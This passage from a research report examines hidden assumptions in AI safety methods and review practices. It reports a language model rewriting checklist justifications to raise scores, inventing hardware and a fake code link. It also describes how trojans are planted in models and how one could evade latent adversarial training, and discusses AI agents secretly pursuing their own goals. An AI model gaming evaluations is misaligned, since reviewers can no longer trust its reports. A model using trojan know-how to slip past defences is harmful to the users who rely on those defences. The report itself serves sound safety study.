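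A third approach uses labels from an easy task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the computer commands. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, well above the label-free methods trained on mostly safe data, but on an 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67. The share of malicious examples made no difference because the probe didn't train on them. This approach needs labels that almost anyone could supply, but it assumes that the model represents truth the same way for arithmetic and for malware.

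Burns has suggested a more general defence, that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of many different groups and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and that each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth. Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement remains open. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that training on labels has its own serious problem, since people can't supply accurate labels for questions beyond their abilities, and they don't claim to know which problem is harder to solve.

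A method that finds the wrong feature still gives confident and consistent answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There are no known cases to test it on, so its failure "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They recommend testing such methods first on tasks that have known answers and similar difficulties, but warn that the real task may contain difficulties nobody thought to include in the tests.

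## How can a reviewer find an assumption that the authors did not state?

A reviewer can list everything that went into the method, including the choices its developers made while testing it, and then look for two situations that the method can't distinguish. The reviewer might be a conference referee or an engineer deciding whether to use the method.

### Six steps

1. Rewrite the claim as a comparison, stating what the method does without and which earlier method needed it. For dynamic shielding, "no prior system knowledge" becomes "no model of how the system behaves, unlike most earlier shields".
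2. List every input, including thresholds, network layers, stopping rules and the way the method turns continuous readings into symbols. Find out who chose each one and whether they looked at labelled examples to do it. In contrast-consistent search, the true answers decided which side of the probe counted as "true".
3. Build a counterexample pair, in which an output is safe in one situation but unsafe in another that looks identical to the method. Water tanks at 50 and 80 litres both look "safe" to a dynamic shield, but ten more steps with the valve open could fill only the second.
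4. Check whether the authors changed a standard benchmark, and whether a user could make the same change to a real system. Waga and colleagues removed hidden randomness from their benchmarks, which the owner of a real machine can't do.
5. Ask for an experiment that breaks the assumption on purpose. Fiedler and colleagues did this to SafeOpt by giving it a norm that was too low.
6. Ask whether a user could check the assumption before deployment, and would notice if it failed later. Test flights can't put an upper limit on SafeOpt's norm, and a crash may be the first sign that the guess was too low.

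The advice to list settings as inputs extends a published recommendation from another branch of machine learning. Impossibility proofs often use counterexample pairs, and researchers have deliberately broken assumptions before, as when Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to film reviews. This report adapts both techniques into steps for a reviewer. The other three steps, and the order of all six, are generalisations from the cases above.

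### Settings as hidden inputs

The published recommendation comes from research on *domain generalization*, in which a classifier trains on several kinds of data and then has to classify a new kind. For example, it might learn to recognise animals in photographs, paintings and sketches, and then have to recognise them in cartoons. Someone has to choose its settings before seeing any cartoons. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that some researchers had not described how they chose the settings, so they might have used the test data.

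Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing an algorithm's settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as training the classifier. Choosing them requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. They therefore call an algorithm "incomplete" if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

They trained 45,900 networks to compare such rules. The choice of rule mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. One of the algorithms they tested, invariant risk minimization, looks for features whose link to the label stays the same in every domain.

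| How to choose the settings | What this assumes | Accuracy of ordinary training | Accuracy of invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on held-back data from the training domains | The new domain resembles the old ones | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Hide each training domain in turn and test on it | Old and new domains come from a common source | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test on data from the new domain | Someone has labelled data from the new domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

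When settings are chosen using labelled data from the new domain, invariant risk minimization beats ordinary training by almost 12 percentage points. When they are chosen by either of the two rules that a real user could follow, the difference is about 2 points at most, and neither algorithm does much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Invariant risk minimization can evidently learn useful features, but a user wouldn't know which settings it needs to learn them.

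Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that the developers of an algorithm specify a selection rule. They also recommend that researchers who use the test domain to choose settings label those results clearly and limit how often they look at that domain. Their own experiments allowed 20 looks per algorithm. Some later work follows the recommendation, such as *SAND-mask* (2021), which presents separate results for settings chosen on the training domains and on the test domain.

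When developers state their rule, readers can see which assumption it contains, but nobody can test that assumption in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that "only time can tell" whether the choice was good.

### A fresh case

*Latent adversarial training* is a good test for the six steps, because its purpose is to protect a model from failures that nobody has found yet. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them. This misses failures they can't find. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, instead disturb the model's activations:

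1. The developers choose one layer of the network. For an input x, let f(x) be the activations at that layer and g the rest of the network, which turns them into an output.
2. A program searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the output as wrong as possible.
3. The developers train the model to give the right output y anyway.

Over all training examples, the goal is

min over the model's weights of Σ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

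where L measures how wrong the output is and ε limits the size of the change. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, and ε were 0.5, the program could move them to 2.3 and 1.4, since √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Without a limit, it could force almost any output, and the model would have nothing useful to learn.

Suppose an attacker has tampered with a model's training data so that the word "alpha" makes the model produce nonsense. This kind of hidden response is called a *trojan*. Nobody else knows the trigger, and trying every word and phrase would take too long. But the trigger must work by producing some unusual state inside the model, and a program that alters the activations directly might reach that state without finding the word.

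Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each of several models and then trained the models further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and random changes to the activations. They measured performance on normal data, new kinds of attack and the trojans.

In image classification, latent adversarial training gave all the best tradeoffs between normal performance and robustness. In text classification, it gave most of the balanced ones. For text generation, Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in a chat model in two experiments that differed in their training data. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better with one dataset, and adversarial training did better with the other.

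### Rewriting the claim

The paper appeared in a journal the following year under the same title. In that version's abstract, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2025) claim to defend against failures "without leveraging knowledge of what they are". The 2024 abstract has the narrower claim that the method works "without generating inputs that elicit them".

Stated as a comparison, the claim would be that latent adversarial training, unlike adversarial training, needs no inputs that trigger the failure. That holds for the image experiments. In the text experiments, however, the version of adversarial training that Casper and colleagues used for comparison didn't use any triggering text either. It altered the list of numbers that represents each word. So the difference there is how deep in the network the changes occur, and the advantage of latent adversarial training depends on choosing the right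 depth.

### Tracing the inputs

Casper and colleagues tried the method in different layers and kept one where it "performed well overall". For the text classifier, an appendix describes one such comparison, which measured AUROC both on ordinary text and on text that people had written to fool a classifier. Layer 3 of 24 did best, and they used it for the main results. The comparison repeats the main experiment, so the attacks may well have influenced the choice of layer, even though they were new to the trained model.

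The size limit ε and the stopping point raise a similar problem. Casper and colleagues trained models with various limits, tested each at several points during training, and plotted all the results. They then compared the methods by their *Pareto frontiers*, which contain the results that no other result beats on both normal performance and robustness. Suppose three runs came out like this:

| ε | Normal accuracy | Trojans resisted |
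|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 79% | 70% |
| 4 | 78% | 30% |

The frontier contains the first two runs, and most people would choose ε = 2. A developer who doesn't know about the trojans sees only the middle column and would choose ε = 1. The frontier shows that good settings exist, but finding them takes examples of the failure. Adversarial training was evaluated the same way, so the comparison between the methods is reasonably fair, but neither curve shows what a developer should expect from a single run.

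The training data also contain knowledge. For text generation, Casper and colleagues used 10,000 examples with labels such as "harmless". They knew that these examples contained no trojans, because they had planted the trojans themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check this by searching the data for it.

The program also relies on an input that is easy to miss, the range of activations in clean data. It keeps all the altered activations between the lowest and highest values in the current clean batch. Casper and colleagues do this so that the changes don't push the model into states unrelated to real inputs.

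### Two models that look the same

A reviewer can use that last restriction to build a counterexample pair, such as two models whose activations never rise above 4 on clean text and that respond identically to every state the program can reach. Only the second model has a trojan, in which the word "alpha" pushes one activation to 9 and triggers a harmful response.

The program can't raise an activation to 9 in either model, whatever the value of ε, so it finds the same errors in both. A developer watching the training would see the same numbers for both models and might declare both safe. Training could still remove the trojan by accident, since it changes weights that the trojan may depend on, but the training goal doesn't reward removing it.

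The hidden assumption is therefore that unknown failures involve internal states close to those that clean data produce. This is plausible for many failures, and the experiments support it for the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted. But the experiments can't show that it holds for a trojan whose designer knows about the defence and aims for an internal state that the defence doesn't cover.

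### Benchmarks, deliberate tests and silent failures

Checking for altered benchmarks reveals little in this case. Casper and colleagues left out two attacks from a standard collection of 20 image attacks, but these were the two most like the attack used in training, which kept the test to unfamiliar attacks. The planted trojans are artificial. In the text classifier, for example, each was one mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data. Someone trying to hide a trojan might plant it differently, but researchers who study trojans usually have to plant their own.

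Casper and colleagues already report some of the evidence that a deliberate test would provide. They compare layers, and their results also show that a badly chosen setting can do harm. Some configurations of all three training methods made a trojan in a text generator more entrenched, even though the training data were clean.

A reviewer could ask the researchers to choose the layer, the size limit and the stopping point using some failures, then test on others. For example, they could tune on four of the eight trojans and test on the other four. A harder version would tune on trojans and test on *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training), which Casper and colleagues left for future work. The result would depend on how similar the two groups of failures are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's equivalent rule, which hides each training domain in turn, did worse on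 average than testing on familiar data.

Before deployment, a user can measure performance on clean data but not resistance to an unknown trojan. If training had entrenched the trojan, the model could still perform well on every test the user could run. Casper and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" for a similar reason. They also write in the limitations section that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that it is hard to choose the size limit in a principled way. They disclosed the most important problem, but neither abstract mentions it.

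### Do good settings carry over?

If the same settings worked for most models and most failures, developers could copy them without needing examples of failure. Later studies give some support for this, but their findings differ on which layers to use.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo, Casper and colleagues, 2024) introduces a *targeted* version of latent adversarial training. This version steers the model towards a particular kind of bad output, such as instructions for a crime, so developers must supply examples of what they want to prevent. The team experimented with different layers before choosing four spaced evenly through the network, and tried several values for the limit on the size of the perturbations.

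The extra knowledge was useful. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. This succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 13.5% after ordinary training to refuse, and 6.8% after training that combined the targeted method with changes to the word representations. The untargeted method, which does not use knowledge of the failure, was about as good as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

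Sheshadri and colleagues also state their claim about trojans more exactly. They say their method removes trojans when the trigger is unknown and the response is "only vaguely specified", so a reader can tell that a developer needs some idea of the response but does not need to know the trigger.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) reused a setting from earlier work. They applied the untargeted method at layer 4 of Llama 2, which they call the "optimal configuration" identified by Casper and colleagues. But Casper and colleagues had picked that layer for experiments on trojans and harmful text, while Abbas and colleagues studied attacks that remove a model's tendency to refuse. They found mixed effects on robustness. They didn't train a model at any other hidden layer, so it is unclear whether a different layer would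 have helped.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026). Its developers chose the layers and the limit on the size of activation changes (ε) using one model, Qwen3-8B, and kept them unchanged for other model families. Larger changes made attacks less successful, but the benefit levelled off above ε = 1, so a developer wouldn't need to find an exact value. This makes the method much less dependent on tuning, although the developers still needed known attacks to find out whether the settings worked.

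*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) used a small language model, BERT-base, to sort customers' questions to a bank. In this case, by contrast, changing the word representations at the start of the network gave far higher accuracy than changing any later layer.

| Study | Model | Layers that did best or that the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | ResNet-50, for images | Near the output |
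| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large, 24 layers | 3 |
| Casper and colleagues | Llama 2, 32 layers | 4 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 2, 32 layers | 8, 16, 24 and 30 together |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Qwen3-8B | 8 to 16, when using only one |
| *Small Data, Big Noise* | BERT-base | Word representations |

These studies had different goals and used different versions of the method, so the table can't show why the best layer varies. But it suggests that a developer with a new model and an unknown failure can't rely on a layer number from an earlier paper.

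### A comment and a correction

A reviewer of the journal version could have written something like this:

> The training uses no inputs that trigger the failures, which is an advantage. However, you chose the layer after comparing results across layers, and the appendix suggests that this comparison included the adversarial test set. Could you state which data you used, and report the results when you choose the layer, perturbation size and stopping point on one group of failures and test on another? You say in the abstract that the defence uses no knowledge of the failures. If good settings depend on examples of failure, the abstract should mention this. Your limitations section already explains the problem clearly, so I am asking you to move that information to the abstract, not to weaken the result.

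The corrected sentence in the abstract could read:

> We use latent adversarial training to defend against failures without training on inputs that elicit them. However, the results depend on the layer and perturbation size, and we used known attacks and trojans to compare these settings.

This makes the sentence longer but keeps every claim that the experiments support. The authors can also do the work requested in the comment in a few days if they still have the planted trojans and the code.

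### Which assumptions are worth reporting?

One could object that this procedure produces an endless list of assumptions. Latent adversarial training also assumes that the computer adds correctly and that nobody swaps the model for another one after training. A reviewer who demanded a statement of every such condition would make the important ones hard to find.

Two questions can help a reviewer rank unstated assumptions. If the assumption were false, would the safety claim fail, or would the method only work less well? Could a user check the assumption before deployment or while the system is running?

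| If the assumption is false | Can a user check it? | Where to state it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety claim fails | No | In the abstract, next to the claim | SafeOpt's limit on the norm |
| The safety claim fails | Yes | With the claim's conditions, together with the check | The solver in Yin and colleagues' filter has converged |
| The method only works less well | Either | In the main text or an appendix | LoSBO's β, which affects only the choice of the next test |

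In latent adversarial training, the choice of layer and the size limit belong in the abstract, as does at least a brief statement of the assumption that the program can reach the unknown failure. Casper and colleagues also had to decide how to measure the size of a change, since some activations vary more than others. They tried two measures and found no clear difference, so they were right to put the comparison in an appendix.

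The ranking takes judgement because users can often check an assumption only partly. For example, the test by Baheri and Wei detected a missing fact in some situations but not in others. A reviewer should give some credit for a partial check, but the abstract should still state the assumption if the check could easily miss a dangerous violation.

Researchers can also sometimes make an assumption true. adamShimi discusses the assumption that a problem has limits, such as a maximum load on a bridge, and accepts three ways to deal with a missing limit: solve the problem without one, find a limit that really holds, or enforce one. adamShimi warns against assuming a limit just because a proof needs it, which fairly describes what happened with the norm in safe Bayesian optimization. An engineer can enforce a limit by fitting a device that physically stops a motor from turning too fast, and a reviewer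 can then ask about the device.

A reviewer who has run out of ideas can use the essay's other five assumptions as prompts. Can researchers study the danger directly? Can they try again after a mistake? Will the future resemble an average of what could happen now? Can they study the system apart from its surroundings? Will it respond to a correction in a predictable way? adamShimi wrote these questions with very powerful AI in mind and thinks the answer is usually no for such systems. For a towel-folding robot, most of the answers are yes, so a reviewer can move on quickly.

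adamShimi takes the term "epistemological vigilance" from a book by three sociologists, who had borrowed it from the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. In one of the essay's examples, researchers ask children to sort their games into three categories, then treat the result as proof that the categories are right. The children had no way to object to them. A safety benchmark can have the same flaw if its designers test a method only on the dangers that the method's abstraction can describe.

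Another objection is that asking authors to state their assumptions punishes the candid ones. Waga and colleagues state all the main requirements of dynamic shielding somewhere in their paper, and Casper and colleagues admit that their method is hard to configure. A reviewer who only counted stated assumptions would prefer a paper that omitted them. This is a real risk because copying a weakness from the limitations section takes a minute, while finding one that the authors left out may take days.

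The six steps reduce this risk if reviewers apply them to every paper, including those with no limitations section. An assumption then counts against a claim because of its effect on safety, regardless of who found it. Authors who state and test an assumption should get credit for doing part of the reviewer's work. adamShimi similarly argues that the mistake is "to not even consider" a debatable assumption, rather than to hold one.

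Some unfairness would remain, because an abstract that states its conditions looks weaker than a competitor's that omits them, and a reviewer who sees only one of the two papers can't correct for that.

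## Do checklists, reviews and audits get assumptions disclosed?

Checklists, reviews and audits get some assumptions disclosed, but there is little evidence of how many they miss. Most experiments on reviewing count how many planted errors reviewers find. Unstated assumptions are harder to plant and count because there is no wrong sentence for a reviewer to point to.

### What conferences ask for

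NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification. Three parts of the 2026 version deal with assumptions:

- Claims: the abstract or introduction should state the important assumptions along with the claims.
- Limitations: authors should point out strong assumptions, discuss how robust the results are if these fail, and spell out implicit ones.
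- Theory: every theorem should state or reference all its assumptions.

If authors followed the first guideline strictly, many of the gaps described earlier would close. Prajapat and colleagues, for example, would have to mention the limit on the norm in their abstract. But authors decide for themselves which assumptions are important, and Prajapat and colleagues call theirs standard. Authors who haven't noticed an assumption can also answer "yes" to all three questions in good faith.

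The NeurIPS organisers developed the checklist in 2021 with dozens of researchers and took some of the wording from earlier checklists (NeurIPS, 2021). ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, asks authors about strong and implicit assumptions in almost the same words.

NeurIPS also tries to protect candid authors. Its 2026 checklist says reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations. The 2025 reviewer guidelines say authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for such honesty, and the 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets repeat this. The 2026 guidelines for other types of paper don't include that sentence, but they ask reviewers to consider whether authors are honest about weaknesses. None of these documents shows whether reviewers follow the instructions.

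For theory papers, NeurIPS asks reviewers to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the conventions of the field. This suits mathematics, where a result under restrictive conditions is often the first step to a general one. It works less well for safety claims, because an assumption can be common in a field and still be impossible for a user to check, as with SafeOpt's limit on the norm.

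Page limits are also a problem. The main text of a NeurIPS paper can have at most nine pages, and reviewers may skip the appendix. The checklist doesn't count towards the limit, but a paragraph about assumptions in the main text leaves less space for the results.

### A trial of a checklist assistant

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, built on the language model GPT-4, that authors could try before the 2024 conference. The assistant compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered 184 papers, some more than once, for a total of 234 submissions.

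The assistant sometimes rightly asked for assumptions to be disclosed. A study of citation bias had answered "N/A" to the theory question because it had no theorems. The assistant accepted this but suggested stating the assumptions behind the study's statistical models.

About 70% of the 63 authors who completed both surveys found the assistant useful, but most of the changes they planned had little to do with assumptions. Of 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned more detailed justifications in the checklist, and at most two mentioned the discussion of limitations. When authors resubmitted a paper with a revised justification, the new justification was more than twice as long as the old one in over half of cases.

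A justification can be longer without the paper being better. Goldberg and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the justifications to get higher scores, without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that wasn't in the papers or included a made-up link to the code.

The assistant also marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, so authors couldn't easily tell a serious omission from a trivial one. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4. The trial had no control group, so we can't tell whether the assistant improved the papers. It also didn't test the checklist itself, which would require comparing papers written with and without one.

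### How much do human reviewers find?

In the best-known experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, a reviewer found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

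Journals usually ask several reviewers, which helps. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors and their misses were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that one expert overlooks is often hard for others to spot too.

Training reviewers seems to make little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect on report quality, although the estimate is imprecise. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper with or without training. Finding a counterexample pair for an unfamiliar method could easily take longer.

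Omissions may be even harder to spot than errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. This result is closer to the problem of hidden assumptions, because a reporting deficiency is usually something the authors should have stated and didn't. Medical reviewers also have an advantage over reviewers of a new kind of safety filter, because published guidelines list what a trial report must contain and no such list exists for the filter.

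### Tests of AI reviewers

AI systems now review papers too, and researchers have tested them in a similar way. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 errors that each undermined a key claim of a published paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one planted error each. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers.

| Test | Date | Share of planted errors found |
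|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | November 2025 | 39.1% for the best of five models, which could name ten suspect passages per paper |
| *ProReviewer* | June 2026 | 27% for the best system |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics papers | November 2026 | At most 2.3% for two open models, 40.7% for a system from Stanford, about 70% for a system called Skepthical |

The tests used different papers and errors, so the table doesn't show a trend, but it does show that the choice of system matters greatly. A system's design matters as well as its underlying model. ProReviewer, which runs on a small model, found more errors than a rival system running on a model about fifty times larger. However, ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

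Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted.

A few of the errors planted in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) resemble the exaggerated labels that this report is about. They strengthen claims beyond what the results support, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". A reviewer can catch this by comparing the claim with the results in the same paper. That often won't work for a hidden assumption, because the claim and the results can agree as long as the assumption holds.

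### Has anyone tested for missing statements?

The closest attempt is *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing clauses and others by deleting them. The leading models found nearly all of the first set of errors, and making harder ones required deleting text. Different models caught quite different errors, so a journal could find more by combining several.

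A deleted clause is a good stand-in for an undisclosed assumption, but the test's 100 errors range from statistics to causal reasoning, so an overall score would not show how well a model finds undisclosed assumptions. The test also didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would get a perfect score.

Researchers could test this more directly by taking safety papers that state their assumptions clearly, deleting those statements, and asking reviewers what the safety claim depends on. For instance, they could delete "under linear system dynamics" from Yin and colleagues' list of contributions, along with every other mention of linearity. Giving other reviewers the original paper would show how often they complain about assumptions that the authors did state.

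Corrected papers would make an even more realistic test, because nobody planted their errors. For example, early versions of the WATCH paper were missing an assumption. A tester could give reviewers one of those versions and use the correction as the answer key, provided the reviewers, human or AI, hadn't already seen it.

### A catalogue of published assumptions

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) studied what authors disclose in papers on *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls a physical machine such as a car or a drone. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024.

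They define an assumption as a condition that connects a proof to the real world. Suppose engineers use design data x to prove a guarantee for a model m. The guarantee carries over to the real machine w in its environment e only if certain conditions link m and x to w and e. One such condition is that the data on the road will resemble the training data.

Li and colleagues searched for phrases like "assume", "provided that" and "subject to", and also recorded implied assumptions. They left out statements too vague to be false, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with several labels, which gave 637 labels.

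| Category | What it includes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The chosen abstraction, how well the model fits the machine, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, simulators and other outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physical laws, limits of motors, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Measurement noise, lost readings, reliability of object detection | 8.5% |

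Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but few papers stated what the sensors had to detect for the machine to be safe. Li and colleagues conclude that many authors take accurate sensing for granted. They also found that engineers often use neural networks but rarely specify the networks' properties. As an example of good practice, they cite a proof by Yang and Ozay that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which an engineer can check by counting.

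The conclusion about sensing is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. A low count could mean that authors left assumptions out, or that their guarantees didn't need them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search probably under-represented research on perception, and that they may have counted some assumptions about sensors under the broad label for abstractions. To count the missing assumptions, they would have needed to work out what each of the 321 guarantees requires and compare that with the assumptions stated in the text.

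Their advice to authors is still useful. They recommend stating whether a guarantee depends on where the machine starts, what quality of sensing it needs, and how the results change when sensing gets worse. They also propose a standard form for guarantees that involve chance:

P(P(the guarantee holds in a run) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is about the machine's runs, and the outer one is about the data that engineers happened to collect. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 out of 100 teams that each collected their own data would get a machine that is safe in at least 95% of runs. Stating both numbers keeps readers from confusing the two probabilities.

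### What AI companies disclose

Conference rules don't apply to the safety claims that AI companies make about their own models. Twelve companies have published *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median overall score was 18%.

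One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions that must hold for its measures against losing control of an AI system to work. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. It recognised that such measures depend on assumptions, for example about how a model tends to behave, but didn't list the assumptions behind each measure. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and a company might discuss its assumptions elsewhere, such as in a report on a particular model. Most frameworks also said very little about measures against loss of control, so they had little to state assumptions about. The scores reflect whether a topic appears, not how well the company handles it. Some are out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had also helped to write one of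 the frameworks, G42's.

A *safety case* gives an auditor more to work with. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries out a way to search such arguments for simplifications that aren't literally true and judge whether each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. For example, a safety case might treat two code reviewers as independent. That may be true enough for two people from different teams, but not for two copies of the same language model, which would tend to miss the same bugs.

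Barrett and colleagues' trial concerned an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. They adapted a safety case that Google DeepMind had published to RobotCorp's situation. In the process, they withdrew a justification they had carried over for relying on human oversight, and they raised three timing problems. RobotCorp might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the safety case was still in force, and faulty code might already be in robots that customers were using.

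Barrett and colleagues rate the search for simplifications among the most valuable additions to current practice. The trial shows that a team can do such a search and that the results can change the argument. The number of assumptions the team missed is unknown, because nobody knew the full list. Barrett and colleagues also note that AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases for the models they sell, so a real RobotCorp would have less to examine.

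The timing of a safety case also matters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly written after development and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers instead justify safety through the decisions they made while designing the aircraft. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. By then, a developer who finds a bad assumption has fewer ways to fix it, and rewording the argument is easier.

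### The same conclusion for different reasons

Two safety cases for advanced AI can give different reasons for concluding that a model is safe enough. According to Stelling and colleagues, the typical reasons are that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, and that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Readers who see only the words "low risk" can't tell whether that conclusion depends on the model's limited capabilities or on its safeguards. This matters because a conclusion based on limited capabilities may stop holding as soon as the company trains a stronger model, while one based on safeguards could last longer if they also work on the stronger model.

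Even a company that states its reasons clearly may not do what its documents describe. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company that has good practices but documents them sparsely from one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. None of the twelve frameworks they assessed included a promise not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

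### Costs and access

| Practice | What it can bring to light | Known cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author checklist | Assumptions that the authors have noticed | A sentence or two per question | The authors' own knowledge |
| Human peer review | Some errors and omissions in the text | About two hours per reviewer | The paper |
| AI review | Contradictions, exaggerated claims and some missing statements | Computing time, plus human time to check false alarms | The paper |
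| Catalogue of assumptions | Subjects that a whole field seldom mentions | Labelling 423 assumptions by hand | Published papers |
| Grading of company frameworks | Subjects that a company's policy leaves out | 780 scores with over 100,000 words of explanation | Public documents |
| Search of a safety case | Simplifications in the argument | Not reported | The safety case and details of the system |
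| Independent audit of a company | Differences between a company's documents and its actual practice | Not reported | Internal documents and test data |

The practices that take the least effort rely on the text alone, so they are least likely to catch knowledge that entered through the settings or the data. The 2024 checklist included a good question about how authors chose their settings, but a reviewer has to take the answer on trust. Shrivastava and colleagues found the possible label leak in internal coherence maximization while working with the published code. The six-step procedure for reviewers also works best with access to the code. NeurIPS encourages authors to release their code but doesn't generally require it, so a reviewer may have nothing to rerun.
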